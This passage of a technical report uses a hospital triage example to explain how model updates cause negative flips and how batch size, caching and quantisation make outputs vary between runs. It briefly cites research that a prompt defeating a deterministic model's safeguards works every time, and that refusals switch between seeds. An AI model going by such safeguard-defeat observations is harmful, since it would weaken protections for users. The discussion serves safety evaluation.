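$$\text{Acc}_{\text{new}}-\text{Acc}_{\text{old}} = \text{PFR}-\text{NFR} = 5\%-3\% = 2\%.$$

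The two accuracies do not determine the number of negative flips. A rise from 90% to 92% could involve none, or it could involve 80 if the new model corrects all 100 of the old mistakes and makes 80 new ones. To find the number, the hospital has to keep the old model's result for every message and compare it with the new model's.

Those 30 messages can do more harm than the 50 improvements do good, because staff have had time to adapt to the old mistakes and nobody is looking out for the new ones. For example, if the old model always sent requests for repeat prescriptions to general enquiries, a clerk there probably forwards them every afternoon.

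The same effect can break the hospital's main claim, that the assistant misses fewer than 1 urgent message in 1,000. Suppose the old model misses 30 of 10,000 urgent test messages, all of them in Polish, so the hospital has set the portal to send every Polish message straight to a nurse. The new model misses only 18, but 15 of those are in other languages and don't go straight to a nurse. Although the model's own miss rate has dropped from 3 to 1.8 per 1,000, the miss rate of the whole system, including the nurse, has risen from zero to 1.5 per 1,000, which is over the limit.

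Some negative flips come from variation between runs rather than from the update. If a model handles a certain message correctly on 90% of runs, two runs of that same model will show a negative flip on it 9% of the time ($0.9 \times 0.1$). The hospital needs to run both models several times before it can attribute a flip to the update.

### How many flips real updates cause

*MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024) compared successive versions of open-weight models and found that average scores hid many changes in individual results. For each model and task, the researchers, most of them at Apple, trained an adapter, which is a small set of additional weights that specialises the model. They used the same procedure before and after each update. HellaSwag tests whether a model can choose the most plausible continuation of a text, and GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems.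 The last column is derived from the paper's figures by dividing the negative flip rate by the old accuracy.

| Update | Task | Old accuracy | New accuracy | Negative flip rate | Old correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 to Llama 2 | HellaSwag | 72.7% | 72.9% | 10.3% | 14% |
| Phi 1.5 to Phi 2 | HellaSwag | 69.8% | 78.0% | 3.1% | 4% |
| Llama 1 to Llama 2 | GSM8K | 24.5% | 33.1% | 8.5% | 35% |
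| Phi 1.5 to Phi 2 | GSM8K | 30.0% | 48.2% | 5.9% | 20% |
| Vicuna 1.3 to Vicuna 1.5 | GSM8K | 26.7% | 29.9% | 11.6% | 43% |

When Llama 2 replaced Llama 1, about a fifth of HellaSwag items changed between right and wrong, but in nearly equal numbers each way, so the overall score hardly changed. On GSM8K, Llama 2 scored more than 8 points higher than Llama 1 and still failed a third of the problems that Llama 1 had solved. These failures on previously solved problems, called negative flips, were generally more common where the overall improvement was smaller. A minor update that barely changes the score is therefore no safer to accept without testing than one that raises it substantially.

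Echterhoff and colleagues also tested dialogue summaries, and between 33% and 55% got worse. This is less alarming than it seems because they scored each summary by its word overlap with a reference summary and counted any drop in score, however slight, as a negative flip.

These are small models from 2023, and retraining an adapter probably causes some flips by itself. The rates do not apply to current commercial models, which make far fewer mistakes on tasks like these. The negative flip rate cannot exceed the new model's error rate, so a model that is right 99% of the time can newly fail on at most 1% of items. But that maximum is still ten times the hospital's limit of 0.1%.

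### What changes along with the model

Vendors publish migration guides that list differences between an old model and its replacement. These guides are useful evidence because vendors have little reason to exaggerate the difficulty of switching. Suppose the hospital had pinned Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic recommends Sonnet 5.5 instead, and its guide for that model lists many changes that could affect a triage program.

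| What the hospital's old program does | Result with Sonnet 5.5 |
|---|---|
| Sets the temperature to zero | The API rejects the request |
| Supplies the first words of the answer, so that the model has only to add the label | The API rejects the request |
| Forces the model to call the tool that records the flag | The API rejects the request |
| Reads the first block of the reply as the answer | The first block may be reasoning |
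| Limits the output to a few tokens | Reasoning can use up the limit before the label appears |
| Displays notes that the model writes between tool calls | Longer notes vanish from the display, with no error |

The rejected requests are the least dangerous, because the program fails the first time it is tried and somebody has to repair it. The repair can introduce a fault that is harder to notice. The hospital can no longer force a call to the flagging tool, and Anthropic's advice in this case is to let the model choose and to state in the prompt when to use the tool. The model can then write a sensible reply about chest pain without recording a flag, so the request succeeds but nothing reaches the nurse's queue.

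Two changes can make the old output limit too low. Sonnet 5.5 reasons before answering by default, which Sonnet 4.5 did only when the program requested it, and the limit covers both the reasoning and the answer. Sonnet 5.5 also splits text differently, so the same text takes about 30% more tokens. A limit with some slack on the old model may therefore cut off answers on the new one, particularly for long or complicated messages, which matter most to the hospital.

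OpenAI's customers have similar work to do when they move from GPT-4o or GPT-4.1 to the recommended replacement, GPT-6 Luna. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, Luna can call functions through the older Chat Completions interface only when its reasoning is switched off. With reasoning on, the customer has to move to the newer Responses interface and remove requests for log probabilities, which give the probability the model assigned to each token. If the hospital flags a message whenever the probability of "urgent" exceeds 20%, even when another answer is more probable, it would have to give up either the reasoning or the threshold that its miss rate depends on.

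Prompts can also work less well when the model changes. Developers write them by trial and error, adding an instruction whenever the current model does something wrong. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building with GPT‑5* warns that prompts written for GPT-4.1 will not always work on GPT-5. Anthropic's guide to Claude Opus 5 says the model checks its own work without being told to, so an old instruction to double-check now leads to excessive checking. An instruction that once prevented errors now slows the application and could make the hospital's flag arrive too late.

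Anthropic also found that Opus 4.7 interpreted prompts more literally than Opus 4.6 and did not extend an instruction from one item to another. This helps when a prompt is carefully written, but an incomplete prompt may have worked only because the old model filled the gaps. If the hospital's prompt says that chest pain spreading to the left arm is urgent, a more literal model might not apply the rule to pain spreading to the jaw.

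GPT-6 Astra is more likely than its predecessors to ask for clarification, and OpenAI warns that it may stop where a user expects it to make a reasonable assumption and continue. This is often an improvement in a conversation, but the hospital's portal has nobody to answer the question. It receives "How long have you had the pain?" instead of a flag. Astra is also more sensitive to instructions in the files it reads, and conflicting guidance can make it pause. An ambiguity in the triage guideline that the old model ignored could now delay messages.

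An update can also change which requests a model refuses. Sonnet 5.5 declines requests in more categories than Sonnet 5, including some related to biological harm, and Anthropic acknowledges that harmless work can trigger at least one of them. Another category covers requests to reproduce the model's internal reasoning in the reply. A hospital prompt that asks for the full reasoning behind each flag might fall under it. Anthropic offers an option to pass some refused requests automatically to Sonnet 5, but not those in the biological or reasoning categories. If the hospital turns this option on, it is running two models and needs test results for both to support its assurance claim.

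An update can make a model use tools more or less often. Opus 4.7 called tools less often than Opus 4.6 and relied more on reasoning, which Anthropic says gave better results in most cases. The hospital's assistant may be an exception if it has to look up a patient's medication before judging a message about dizziness. Opus 4.7 also tended to delegate less work to subagents (additional copies of a model that handle parts of a task), while Opus 5 delegates more than earlier models. A developer who encouraged delegation in one version might have to limit it in the next.

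Even trying to preserve the old behaviour can cause a fault. Opus 4.8 did not reason by default, so a customer moving to Opus 5 might turn reasoning off to match. Anthropic warns that with reasoning off, Opus 5 occasionally writes a tool call as ordinary text. In the hospital, the command to flag a message would appear in the reply, but the portal would not carry it out. This would make the system less safe even if Opus 5 is better at medicine. Anthropic does not say how often this happens, so the hospital has to measure it.

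Much of the migration can be automated. Anthropic and OpenAI both offer programming tools that can rewrite a customer's code for a new model. OpenAI's *Upgrading to GPT-5.5* gives instructions for this work. The procedure starts by changing the model name and keeping the existing reasoning effort. It allows only small changes to the prompt, and stops if the upgrade would require other changes to the program. It also leaves deliberately pinned model versions unchanged, such as those in tests and evaluation baselines.

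Changing one thing at a time is also good practice for an assurance case. If the hospital replaces the model and rewrites the prompt together, it cannot tell which change caused a new miss. But if it changes only the model, the comparison favours the old model, because somebody spent months tuning the prompt for it, perhaps on the same messages that are now the test set. The hospital therefore needs to test the new model with the old prompt to find out what the update changes, and with a revised prompt to decide whether to use it. The test with the revised prompt should use messages that nobody consulted while revising it.

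### Changed behaviour and lost ability

A 2023 dispute over GPT-4 showed how easily people confuse a change in a model's behaviour with a loss of capability. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the model's March and June 2023 snapshots. The first version of the paper reported that accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, and that the share of answers to programming problems that would run exactly as written fell from 52% to 10%.

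Many readers concluded that GPT-4 had become less capable. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023), Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that every number in the first test was prime. When they tried composite numbers, the March snapshot nearly always answered "prime" and the June snapshot nearly always answered "composite". On a test of primes alone, this change in habit looks like a loss of ability. The programming result had a similar explanation. The June snapshot often surrounded its code with marks that help a chat window display it, which stopped the reply from running as a program. Chen and colleagues had not tested whether the code inside was correct.

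The original results showed a change in behaviour, meaning what a model does with a given prompt. Narayanan and Kapoor were right that they did not show a loss of capability, meaning what a model can do with a suitable prompt. Chen, Zaharia and Zou later added composite numbers to their test and still reported a drop in accuracy from 84% to 51%, little better than chance. They attributed part of the drop to the June snapshot's weaker response to a request for step-by-step reasoning. An application that kept sending the old prompt would have become less accurate, even if a different prompt might have prevented the drop.

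An application depends first on the model's behaviour. If the portal looks for the exact word "urgent" and a new model writes "Urgent." with a capital letter and a full stop, the hospital can miss every emergency even though the model judges every message correctly. Capability matters when choosing a repair. One line of code can handle the capital letter and full stop, and a new prompt may restore step-by-step reasoning, but if the model can no longer recognise an unusual description of a stroke, the hospital needs a different model. Ma, Yang and Kästner (2023) found regressions in toxicity detection after model updates, so the problem is not confined to puzzles about prime numbers.

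### Training a new model to keep the old one's correct answers

Developers who control the training can reduce negative flips directly. Positive-congruent training, which Yan and colleagues proposed for image classifiers, trains the new model to give correct answers and also penalises it for departing from the old model's outputs. The penalty gives more weight to examples that the old model classified correctly, which discourages new errors while leaving the new model free to correct old ones. This is a form of knowledge distillation, in which one model is trained to match another's output probabilities.

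Ensembles, which combine the answers of several models, also reduce negative flips. Echterhoff and colleagues say this happens because combining models evens out their individual quirks, which lowers variance. But running several models for every request is expensive, particularly when each is a large language model.

Their own method, MUSCLE, produces a single language model. It begins with the new base model and an adapter that already performs the task, and then trains the adapter further. At each token of a training text, the procedure checks whether the adapted model's most probable next token is the correct one. If it is, training pulls the probabilities towards those of the new task model. If not, training pulls them towards those of the old one. With $m_i = 1$ where the prediction for token $i$ is wrong and $m_i = 0$ where it is right, the quantity to minimise over $n$ tokens is

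$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[m_i\,\mathrm{KL}\big(P_i^{\text{old}}\,\|\,P_i\big)+(1-m_i)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(P_i^{\text{new}}\,\|\,P_i\big)\Big].$$

$P_i$ is the next-token distribution of the model being trained, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far that distribution is from the other model's. The paper also divides the models' scores by a temperature before comparing them. After training, the application runs only the new model with its adapter.

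MUSCLE reduced the negative flip rate by about 40%, from 10.3% to 6.1%, for the update from Llama 1 to Llama 2 on HellaSwag. It also reduced the rate from 5.9% to 4.2% for the update from Phi 1.5 to Phi 2 on GSM8K. Other updates hardly benefited. The rate rose slightly, from 3.1% to 3.3%, for the update from Phi 1.5 to Phi 2 on HellaSwag. It hardly changed for the update from Phi 1 to Phi 1.5 on GSM8K, while the new model's accuracy fell from 30% to 27%. Phi 1 solved only 3.4% of those problems, so its outputs were of little use for training Phi 1.5.

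The best results call for some caution because the adapted Llama 2 also became more accurate on HellaSwag, rising from 72.9% to 79.5%, and a more accurate model makes fewer errors that could be negative flips. Echterhoff and colleagues suggest that the adapter combines knowledge from both models. They compared six training variants on another task, but every variant used the old model, so the comparison does not show what further training alone would have achieved.

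Customers who rent a model can rarely use either method. Both require access to the new model's training, and MUSCLE also needs the probabilities that the old and new models assign to each token. According to OpenAI's changelog, GPT-6 Astra does not return log probabilities, and OpenAI is closing its self-service fine-tuning. The researchers also did not test updates that change how a model splits text into tokens, as the move from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 5.5 does. The vendor could train for compatibility itself, but it would have to decide which customers' correct answers to preserve, and it has never seen the hospital's labelled messages.

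A hospital that runs open-weight models on its own machines could use MUSCLE if the old and new models share a vocabulary and it has enough labelled messages for training, besides those it keeps for testing. It would also need to check what the new model had learned from the old one, because the method imitates the old model wherever the new one is wrong, even if the old one was wrong too. Echterhoff and colleagues warn that old biases could transfer this way, but they did not study the risk. If the old model played down the symptoms that women describe, the new one could learn to do the same.

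## Why the same request gives different outputs, and what repeatable inference costs

When the hospital compares an old model with a new one, some of the differences would also appear between two runs of the same model. Even with identical weights, prompt and software, the assistant can label a message "urgent" on one run and "routine" on the next. Some of this variation is deliberate, and the rest is a side effect of methods that speed up the arithmetic.

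Sampling is the deliberate source of variation. It uses a sequence of random-looking numbers that the software generates from a starting value called the seed. The same seed always produces the same sequence, so sampling alone does not make a system unrepeatable. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, compare sampling to a simulation, which a researcher can rerun exactly by reusing the seed if the program and its numerical environment stay the same.

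The numerical environment in which a language model runs rarely stays the same, so the scores the model computes for each token can differ slightly between runs. Even greedy decoding, which uses no random numbers, can then produce different text. Hydari and Iqbal also list sources of variation outside the model, such as web pages, databases and retrieved documents. If a doctor updates a patient's medication between two runs of a hospital's assistant, the assistant receives different input on the second. The hospital can exclude this cause by recording what each lookup returned and supplying the recorded results when it repeats the run.

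### Why the order of addition matters

Computers hold a model's numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent. Imagine a machine that keeps three decimal digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts from the left, 1,004 rounds to 1,000, and the second 4 disappears in the same way. If it adds the two small numbers first, they survive:

$$(1000 + 4) + 4 \rightarrow 1000, \qquad 1000 + (4 + 4) = 1008 \rightarrow 1010.$$

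Real hardware keeps more digits in its running totals, but the order of addition still changes the result. In September 2025, *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, demonstrated this with eight numbers whose exact sum is zero. Adding them in 10,000 random orders produced 102 different results, all close to zero.

A language model adds up thousands of products to compute a single internal value, and a graphics processor (GPU) divides this work among many cores. The usual explanation for varying outputs was that the cores finish, and therefore add their results, in an unpredictable order. Willison (2025), in a commentary also titled *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, wrote that he and many others had believed this.

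Thinking Machines Lab rejects the explanation that parallel cores and floating-point numbers together make outputs vary. Some GPU programs let cores add to a shared total in whatever order they finish, using an operation called an atomic add, but the computation that produces a token normally contains no atomic adds. There are usually enough separate sums for each core to compute whole ones, and when several cores have to share a sum, the program can combine their partial results in a fixed order. The lab used parallel cores and floating-point numbers to multiply the same two large matrices 1,000 times on a GPU, and every result was identical to the last bit.

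### From a busy server to a different answer

According to the lab, the main cause is the number of requests the server is processing at the time. Servers combine requests from many users into batches because this uses the hardware much more efficiently, and the batches get larger as the server gets busier.

Batch size can change the order in which the server adds numbers, which can slightly change the scores because of rounding. Each operation, such as a matrix multiplication, runs as a small program called a kernel. A large batch gives every core complete sums to work on. A small batch would leave many cores idle, so a fast kernel splits each sum among several cores and combines the parts at the end. The server would return exactly the same answers if it received the same requests in the same batches again, but a customer controls only one request in the batch. The same problem affects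 models that run on ordinary processors or Google's TPUs.

Rounding usually changes the scores too little to affect the output, but it can matter when two scores are nearly tied. Suppose the assistant's scores for a message about dizziness are 2.00 for "urgent" and 1.99 for "routine". If rounding lowers the first score by 0.02, greedy decoding picks "routine". The same error would have no effect if the scores were 2 and 1. The hospital should therefore be wary of testing only at night, because near-ties may come out differently on a quiet server than on a busy one on Monday morning.

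In a longer answer, one changed token can alter everything after it. Gond, Kamath and colleagues measured this in *LLM-42* (2026) with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They ran 350 requests one at a time, repeated them on a busy server, and compared the two 512-token outputs for each request. Typically, hundreds of tokens matched before the first difference, and some pairs matched completely. After the first difference, most pairs differed again almost immediately.

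Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, 1,000 times at temperature zero, generating 1,000 tokens each time. It got 80 distinct completions, the most common of which occurred 78 times. All 1,000 completions were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at the next token, where the text gives Feynman's place of birth. There, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

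Both statements about Feynman's birthplace are true, and the experiment did not measure accuracy. It used one prompt and one model, so the figure of 80 is not an estimate of how much a triage assistant would vary. The experiment does show that setting the temperature to zero is not enough to make a served model repeatable. When the lab replaced the kernels with versions whose results do not depend on batch size, all 1,000 completions were identical.

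### Cached prompts and compressed weights

Processing one message at a time may not be enough to avoid the problem for a self-hosting hospital, as *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) shows. The study gave several open-weight models 80 tasks, each a conversation in which the model had to call software tools. It used greedy decoding, a fixed seed and a batch size of one. With prefix caching switched off, two runs of the whole workload produced identical tokens and probabilities in all ten configurations.

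Prefix caching, the reuse of stored results for the opening part of a prompt, is on by default in most serving software. The server then computes only the remaining tokens, and handling fewer at a time may change the order in which it adds numbers. The table shows how often this changed the course of a task for Qwen2.5-7B on llama.cpp, a popular program for running models locally. The effect was larger for quantised versions, whose weights are compressed to fewer bits. The gap is the difference in score between the two highest-scoring tokens, and a near-tie is a gap below 0.1.

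| Weights | Tasks that caching changed | Share of tokens at a near-tie | Median change in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 37.4% | 0.6% | 0.028 |
| 8-bit | 59.5% | 0.5% | 0.10 |
| 4-bit | 82.5% | 0.6% | 0.16 |
| 3-bit | 77.1% | 0.6% | 0.14 |

Near-ties were about equally common in all four versions, but caching disturbed the scores several times more in the compressed ones. In the 4-bit version, 5 of the 9 tokens with a gap below 0.03 changed, but none of the 8,038 with a gap above 3 did. Converting the 4-bit weights back to a 16-bit format kept their rounded values but used the 16-bit kernels, and the share of changed tasks fell to 33.4%. The extra instability therefore came mainly from how llama.cpp calculates with compressed weights, so other software may behave differently.

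Whether the cache holds a matching prefix depends on earlier requests, so one patient's message can affect the calculations behind the next patient's answer, even though no information passes between them. Restoring the cache to a known state before each request made the results repeat exactly. llama.cpp also has a second cache, on by default, for whole conversations. In one comparison, two successive runs differed on 31 of 80 tasks with this cache enabled and 1 of 80 with it disabled. A hospital that wants to replay a message has to record the cache state as well as the request, or switch off prefix caching, which makes long conversations slower and more expensive.

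The study found no loss of accuracy despite this variation. On 500 school mathematics problems, caching changed the text of 45.4% of the 4-bit model's answers but changed whether the answer was right on only 12 problems. The model solved 453 without the cache and 459 with it, a difference well within what chance could produce. The models solved too few of the tool-using tasks to show whether caching affects accuracy there.

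*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that changing the batch size, the number of GPUs or the type of GPU can significantly change a model's responses. It finds the effect especially strong in reasoning models, where a rounding difference in an early token can lead to a different chain of reasoning and sometimes a different answer. Even a short final label may therefore change between runs if the model writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning before it.

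### How often the answer itself changes

A nurse who needs only a flag can ignore differences in wording. Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, therefore measured agreement both on the full text and on the answer extracted from it. For a set of questions $Q$ and $N$ identical runs, the total agreement rate is

$$\text{TAR@}N = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q}\mathbf{1}\big[y_{q,1} = y_{q,2} = \dots = y_{q,N}\big].$$

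TARr@N and TARa@N both measure agreement, regardless of whether the answers are correct. For TARr@N, $y$ is the raw response, so a single different character counts as disagreement. For TARa@N, $y$ is the extracted answer, so "The answer is a)" agrees with "a) is the answer".

The researchers tested five models on eight multiple-choice tasks, with ten runs each at temperature zero and a fixed seed. These are some of the results for GPT-4o when the prompt included a few worked examples:

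| Task | Same text in all ten runs | Same answer in all ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| Following directions | 46.0% | 99.6% |
| Logical deduction | 36.8% | 99.6% |
| European history | 9.1% | 81.2% |
| College mathematics | 0.0% | 50.0% |

On college mathematics, GPT-4o answered 44% of the questions correctly in all ten runs and another 44% in only some of them. Many of these changes cancelled out in the overall score, but on some tasks the best and worst runs still differed by 5 to 15 percentage points. A hospital that tested two models once each could see a difference of this size even if the models were equally accurate.

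All five models are old: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, two versions of Llama 3, and Mixtral. Atil and colleagues found that, in the tests with worked examples, models with higher accuracy on a task gave more stable answers. Current models may well do better. Longer outputs were less stable in both the text and the answer. When the researchers ran the smaller Llama model on their own GPUs without the usual speed optimisations, its results were fully repeatable, which fits the later finding about batches.

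Tests of newer models show less variation on some tasks. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) ran GPT-5 three times on a programming task, and its success rate was close to 96% each time. In *ContractBench* (2026), which covers 25 models used as agents, 86.6% of model-task pairs gave the same result on repeated runs. Most of the disagreements came from eight tasks in which the agent had to act before a deadline or stay below a request limit. But three runs can easily miss rare failures. An assistant that misses a message one time in ten would catch it in all three runs 73% of the time ($0.9^3$).

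Whether a model refuses a request can also vary. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) gave open-weight models of 7 to 12 billion parameters the same prompts with five seeds at each of four temperatures. The rate at which a model switched between refusing and complying rose from 7.8% at temperature 0 to 19.4% at temperature 1. A single response matched the overall result of repeated sampling 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1.

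The seed should have no effect at temperature zero, so those 7.8% probably reflect numerical variation or inconsistent grading. The rates apply to small models and may not hold for a current commercial one. But they mean one successful test on a message about an overdose does not show that the assistant will answer every time.

### Small differences over many steps

An agent reads the result of each action before choosing the next, so an early difference can change what it sees for the rest of the run. If each step had a 1% chance of departing from an earlier run, about 40% of runs would have departed by step 50 ($1 - 0.99^{50}$). *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) found that agents' runs do diverge early and concluded that longer tasks therefore produce more varied results. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites similar evidence from Bjarnason and colleagues, whose coding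 agents' runs diverged within the first few percent of their tokens.

Some runs that diverge still reach the same result, but others fail. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), where agents operate business software, one model scored 0.80 on an expense claim in one run and 0.10 in another. The paper attributes such differences to small random choices at decisive moments, such as which application to open first. An agent that spends 50 steps on an unproductive approach may have too few left to recover.

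Overall scores can stay nearly the same while results on individual tasks change. *AgentLens* (2026) ran one coding agent five times, and its average score had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a 100-point scale. Yet for half of the 32 test scenarios, the agent passed in some runs and failed in others. *ReFold* (2026) repeated seven agent configurations at temperature zero on 50 tasks. In six of the seven, the number of solved tasks changed by only one to three, but two to seven tasks went from solved to unsolved, and two to seven went the other way. The other configuration, which worked closest to its context limit, solved 17 tasks in one run and 25 in the next.

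*WatchPoint* (2026) measured the same effect on a larger set of web programming tasks. Of 980 tasks run twice at temperature zero, 113 (11.5%) passed in one run and failed in the other.

The hospital's assistant takes only a step or two, so its output should vary less than a coding agent's. That could change if the hospital let it search patients' records, ask follow-up questions and book appointments.

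### What callers can still set

Until recently, customers could remove deliberate sampling by setting the temperature to zero. Anthropic's API version dated 21 October 2026 removes temperature, top-p and top-k, and returns an error if a program sends any of them. Under earlier versions, the API rejects non-default values for Claude 4.7 and later models. Anthropic recommends guiding the model through the prompt instead. Customers can use the prompt to request a short, consistent format, but this does not turn sampling into greedy decoding.

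OpenAI does not allow custom sampling settings for GPT-6 Astra either, and it withholds the log probabilities that would show directly how close the two leading tokens were. The hospital therefore cannot use them to send every near-tie to a nurse. It has to repeat a request several times, and pay for each repetition, to find out whether the answer is stable.

OpenAI's *How to make your completions outputs consistent with the new seed parameter* (2023) promised only a "best effort" to return the same output when a request was repeated with the same seed. Each response carried a system fingerprint, a code that identified the combination of weights, infrastructure and other settings on OpenAI's servers. In OpenAI's example, five requests at temperature zero with the same seed and the same fingerprint produced four different news items about Mars.

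Microsoft's *Learn how to use reproducible output (preview)* similarly warns that some variation is "not uncommon" even when the seed and fingerprint match, and that longer responses tend to vary more. The fingerprint was still useful for detecting some changes to the vendor's system.

Callers still control what they send and how they use the reply. The hospital can store the complete prompt, including retrieved guidelines and lookup results, so that it can repeat exactly the same request. It can also reduce the ways an answer can vary. OpenAI's Decisions API, which became generally available in October 2026, turns text into typed answers instead of free prose. A fixed set of answers prevents the portal from misreading a change of wording, but the assistant can still switch from "urgent" to "routine".

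If the model has no temperature setting, the hospital should treat each flag as one draw from a range of possible answers. If the model gives "urgent" a probability of 0.9, sampling at a temperature of 1 will miss the message on one run in ten on average, even with repeatable arithmetic.

### Kernels that do not depend on the batch

An organisation that runs its own model can remove the effect of other requests on an output by using batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order whatever else is in the batch. Thinking Machines Lab identified three operations in a typical model that need these kernels and ranked them by difficulty.

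Normalisation rescales the values for each token so that they stay within a useful range. For a list of $d$ values $x_i$ with learned weights $w_i$, the common version, RMSNorm, computes

$$\hat{x}_i = \frac{x_i}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d}x_j^2}}\,w_i.$$

The order of addition matters in the sum under the square root. Each core can add up all of one token's squares when the batch is large, but a fast kernel splits that sum among several cores when the batch is small. The simplest batch-invariant kernel never splits the sum, which leaves some cores idle when the batch is small.

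Matrix multiplication also consists of long sums. Fast libraries split these sums when the batch is small, and switch between hardware instructions that add in different orders. The lab solved this by using one arrangement for every batch size, which made its matrix multiplication about 20% slower than Nvidia's standard library. Gond and colleagues measured a larger slowdown on their GPU, where the lab's kernel peaked at 194 trillion operations per second and the standard one at 527 trillion.

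Attention, in which each token draws on the tokens before it, is the hardest operation to make repeatable because it also sums across the tokens in the text. The server may process a long prompt in several pieces or take part of it from the cache, and the order of addition has to be the same in every case. Fast kernels often split the stored tokens into however many groups suit the hardware, such as four groups of 250 for 1,000 tokens. The lab fixed the group size instead, giving three groups of 256 and one of 232, so that the boundaries stay in the same places however many tokens the server is processing.

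The developers of vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for serving open-weight models, have adopted this approach. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes an SGLang mode built on the lab's work. SGLang also has a sampling routine that derives its random numbers from a seed, so the same input and seed produce the same output even at temperatures above zero, where decoding is not greedy.

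### Decoding fast and checking afterwards

Batch-invariant kernels slow down every request in a batch, including those that do not need repeatable answers. LLM-42, which Gond and colleagues built on SGLang, generates tokens with the ordinary fast kernels and then checks them. Most kernels add in a fixed order for a given input size, even if the order changes with the size, and LLM-42 relies on this.

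The method has three stages:

1. **Decode.** The server generates a group of tokens in the usual way, alongside other users' requests.
2. **Verify.** It runs the model over those tokens again in a pass of fixed size, which always adds in the same order. This is much cheaper than generating them, because the model can process all the tokens at once.
3. **Roll back.** If both passes agree, the server releases the tokens. If they differ, it keeps those before the first mismatch, takes the verifier's token at that point, discards the rest and continues from there.

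The server also replaces the cached intermediate results with those from the verification pass. Otherwise, small differences left in the cache could change a later token even if all the earlier ones matched. Each pass adds at least one verified token, so the process cannot get stuck.

Verifying tokens in small groups is inefficient, but large groups waste more work after a mismatch. In one test, the server had to recompute about 7% of tokens with groups of 32 and 46% with groups of 256. The researchers therefore combined small groups from several requests into one verification pass. More than half of the requests in that test needed no rollback.

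The table compares the measured costs. In the last two rows, 11 requests ran together and only one needed a repeatable answer.

| Method | Ordinary inference | Repeatable inference |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab's kernels in vLLM, first version | 26 seconds | 55 seconds |
| The same with a better attention kernel | 26 seconds | 42 seconds |
| SGLang's deterministic mode | 931 tokens per second | 415 tokens per second |
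| LLM-42 | 931 tokens per second | 911 tokens per second |

When every request had to be repeatable, SGLang's deterministic mode processed 24% to 36% fewer tokens per second than ordinary SGLang. LLM-42 was faster than that mode on seven of the eight workloads and 6% slower on the other. At 12 requests per second, SGLang's deterministic mode raised the median time for a complete answer from 2.15 to 4.64 seconds, and the slowest 1% of requests took at least 28 seconds, up from 13.2.

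These are early figures for small models. Thinking Machines Lab had put little effort into speed, and the comparison with SGLang comes from the developers of the competing method. But the figures suggest that a hospital with a moderate number of messages could tolerate the slowdown from repeatable inference if it runs its own model. Its tests would need to account for the slower responses, since a late flag counts as a failure. A customer of a hosted model cannot add either method, because both require changes to the vendor's serving stack.

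### What repeatability is worth

Repeatability is most useful after something goes wrong. If the assistant misses a heart attack, an engineer can run the same message again, see the same failure, and change one part of the system at a time to find the cause. This works only if the hospital processed the original message in repeatable mode. LLM-42 lets the hospital request repeatability for selected messages, but the hospital can't know beforehand which one it will need to investigate, so it would have to select them all.

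Repeatable inference also allows exact comparison. If an engineer reorganises the portal's code and all 10,000 test messages produce identical text before and after, the hospital can show without statistics that the change had no effect on those messages. Replacing the model or editing the prompt will still change many of the answers. Repeatability then rules out random variation as the cause, but somebody still has to judge whether the new answers are better.

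Repeatable modes use different kernels or an additional checking pass, so a fault in the ordinary kernels may disappear when an engineer turns repeatability on to debug it. A test in repeatable mode could miss a fault like Anthropic's top-k compiler bug, which depended partly on batch size, and the fault could still affect patients if the live system uses the ordinary mode. The hospital should test in the mode it deploys. It also needs to keep hardware and software versions constant, because batch-invariant kernels are guaranteed to give the same result only on the same setup.

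Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stochastic CHAOS* that deterministic inference can be harmful. A language model can give many answers to the same prompt, so testing only the most probable one may miss a rare, dangerous answer. They report that such tests underestimated the risk of harmful outputs, which appeared only when they sampled repeatedly and varied the prompts. They also warn that a prompt that defeats a deterministic model's safeguards once will work every time.

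The argument is strongest when a developer tests with greedy decoding and deploys with sampling. If a model has a 1% chance of giving a dangerous answer to each of 1,000 prompts, a greedy test may find no dangerous answers, while a single pass with sampling would produce about ten. If the deployed system also uses greedy decoding, the test describes its behaviour on those prompts. The argument is therefore mainly against relying on one answer per prompt, and seeded sampling avoids much of that problem. The hospital could run each message with 100 recorded seeds, observe the range of answers, and still reproduce any one of them exactly.

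Joshi and colleagues distinguish bitwise determinism (identical outputs) from distributional reproducibility (stable frequencies of different outputs) and semantic stability (stable meaning or outcome). The hospital's claim about its miss rate depends on stable frequencies, and the nurse needs a stable flag, but neither requires identical text. Bitwise determinism helps engineers and investigators, and its overhead is reasonable if they will use it.

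Repeatability also doesn't make an answer correct for similar messages. In the example of the dizzy patient, "urgent" and "routine" had almost equal scores, so ordinary inference might choose differently from one run to the next. A repeatable system makes the same choice every time for that exact message. But another patient with the same symptoms may write "light-headed" instead of "dizzy", which can shift the scores far more than rounding does. The assistant would then give the two patients different answers, even though each message would get the same answer every time it was tested.

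## How wording and format change the answer

Even a fully repeatable model scores "light-headed" and "dizzy" differently, because it receives them as different tokens. It converts each token into numbers and computes everything else from those numbers.

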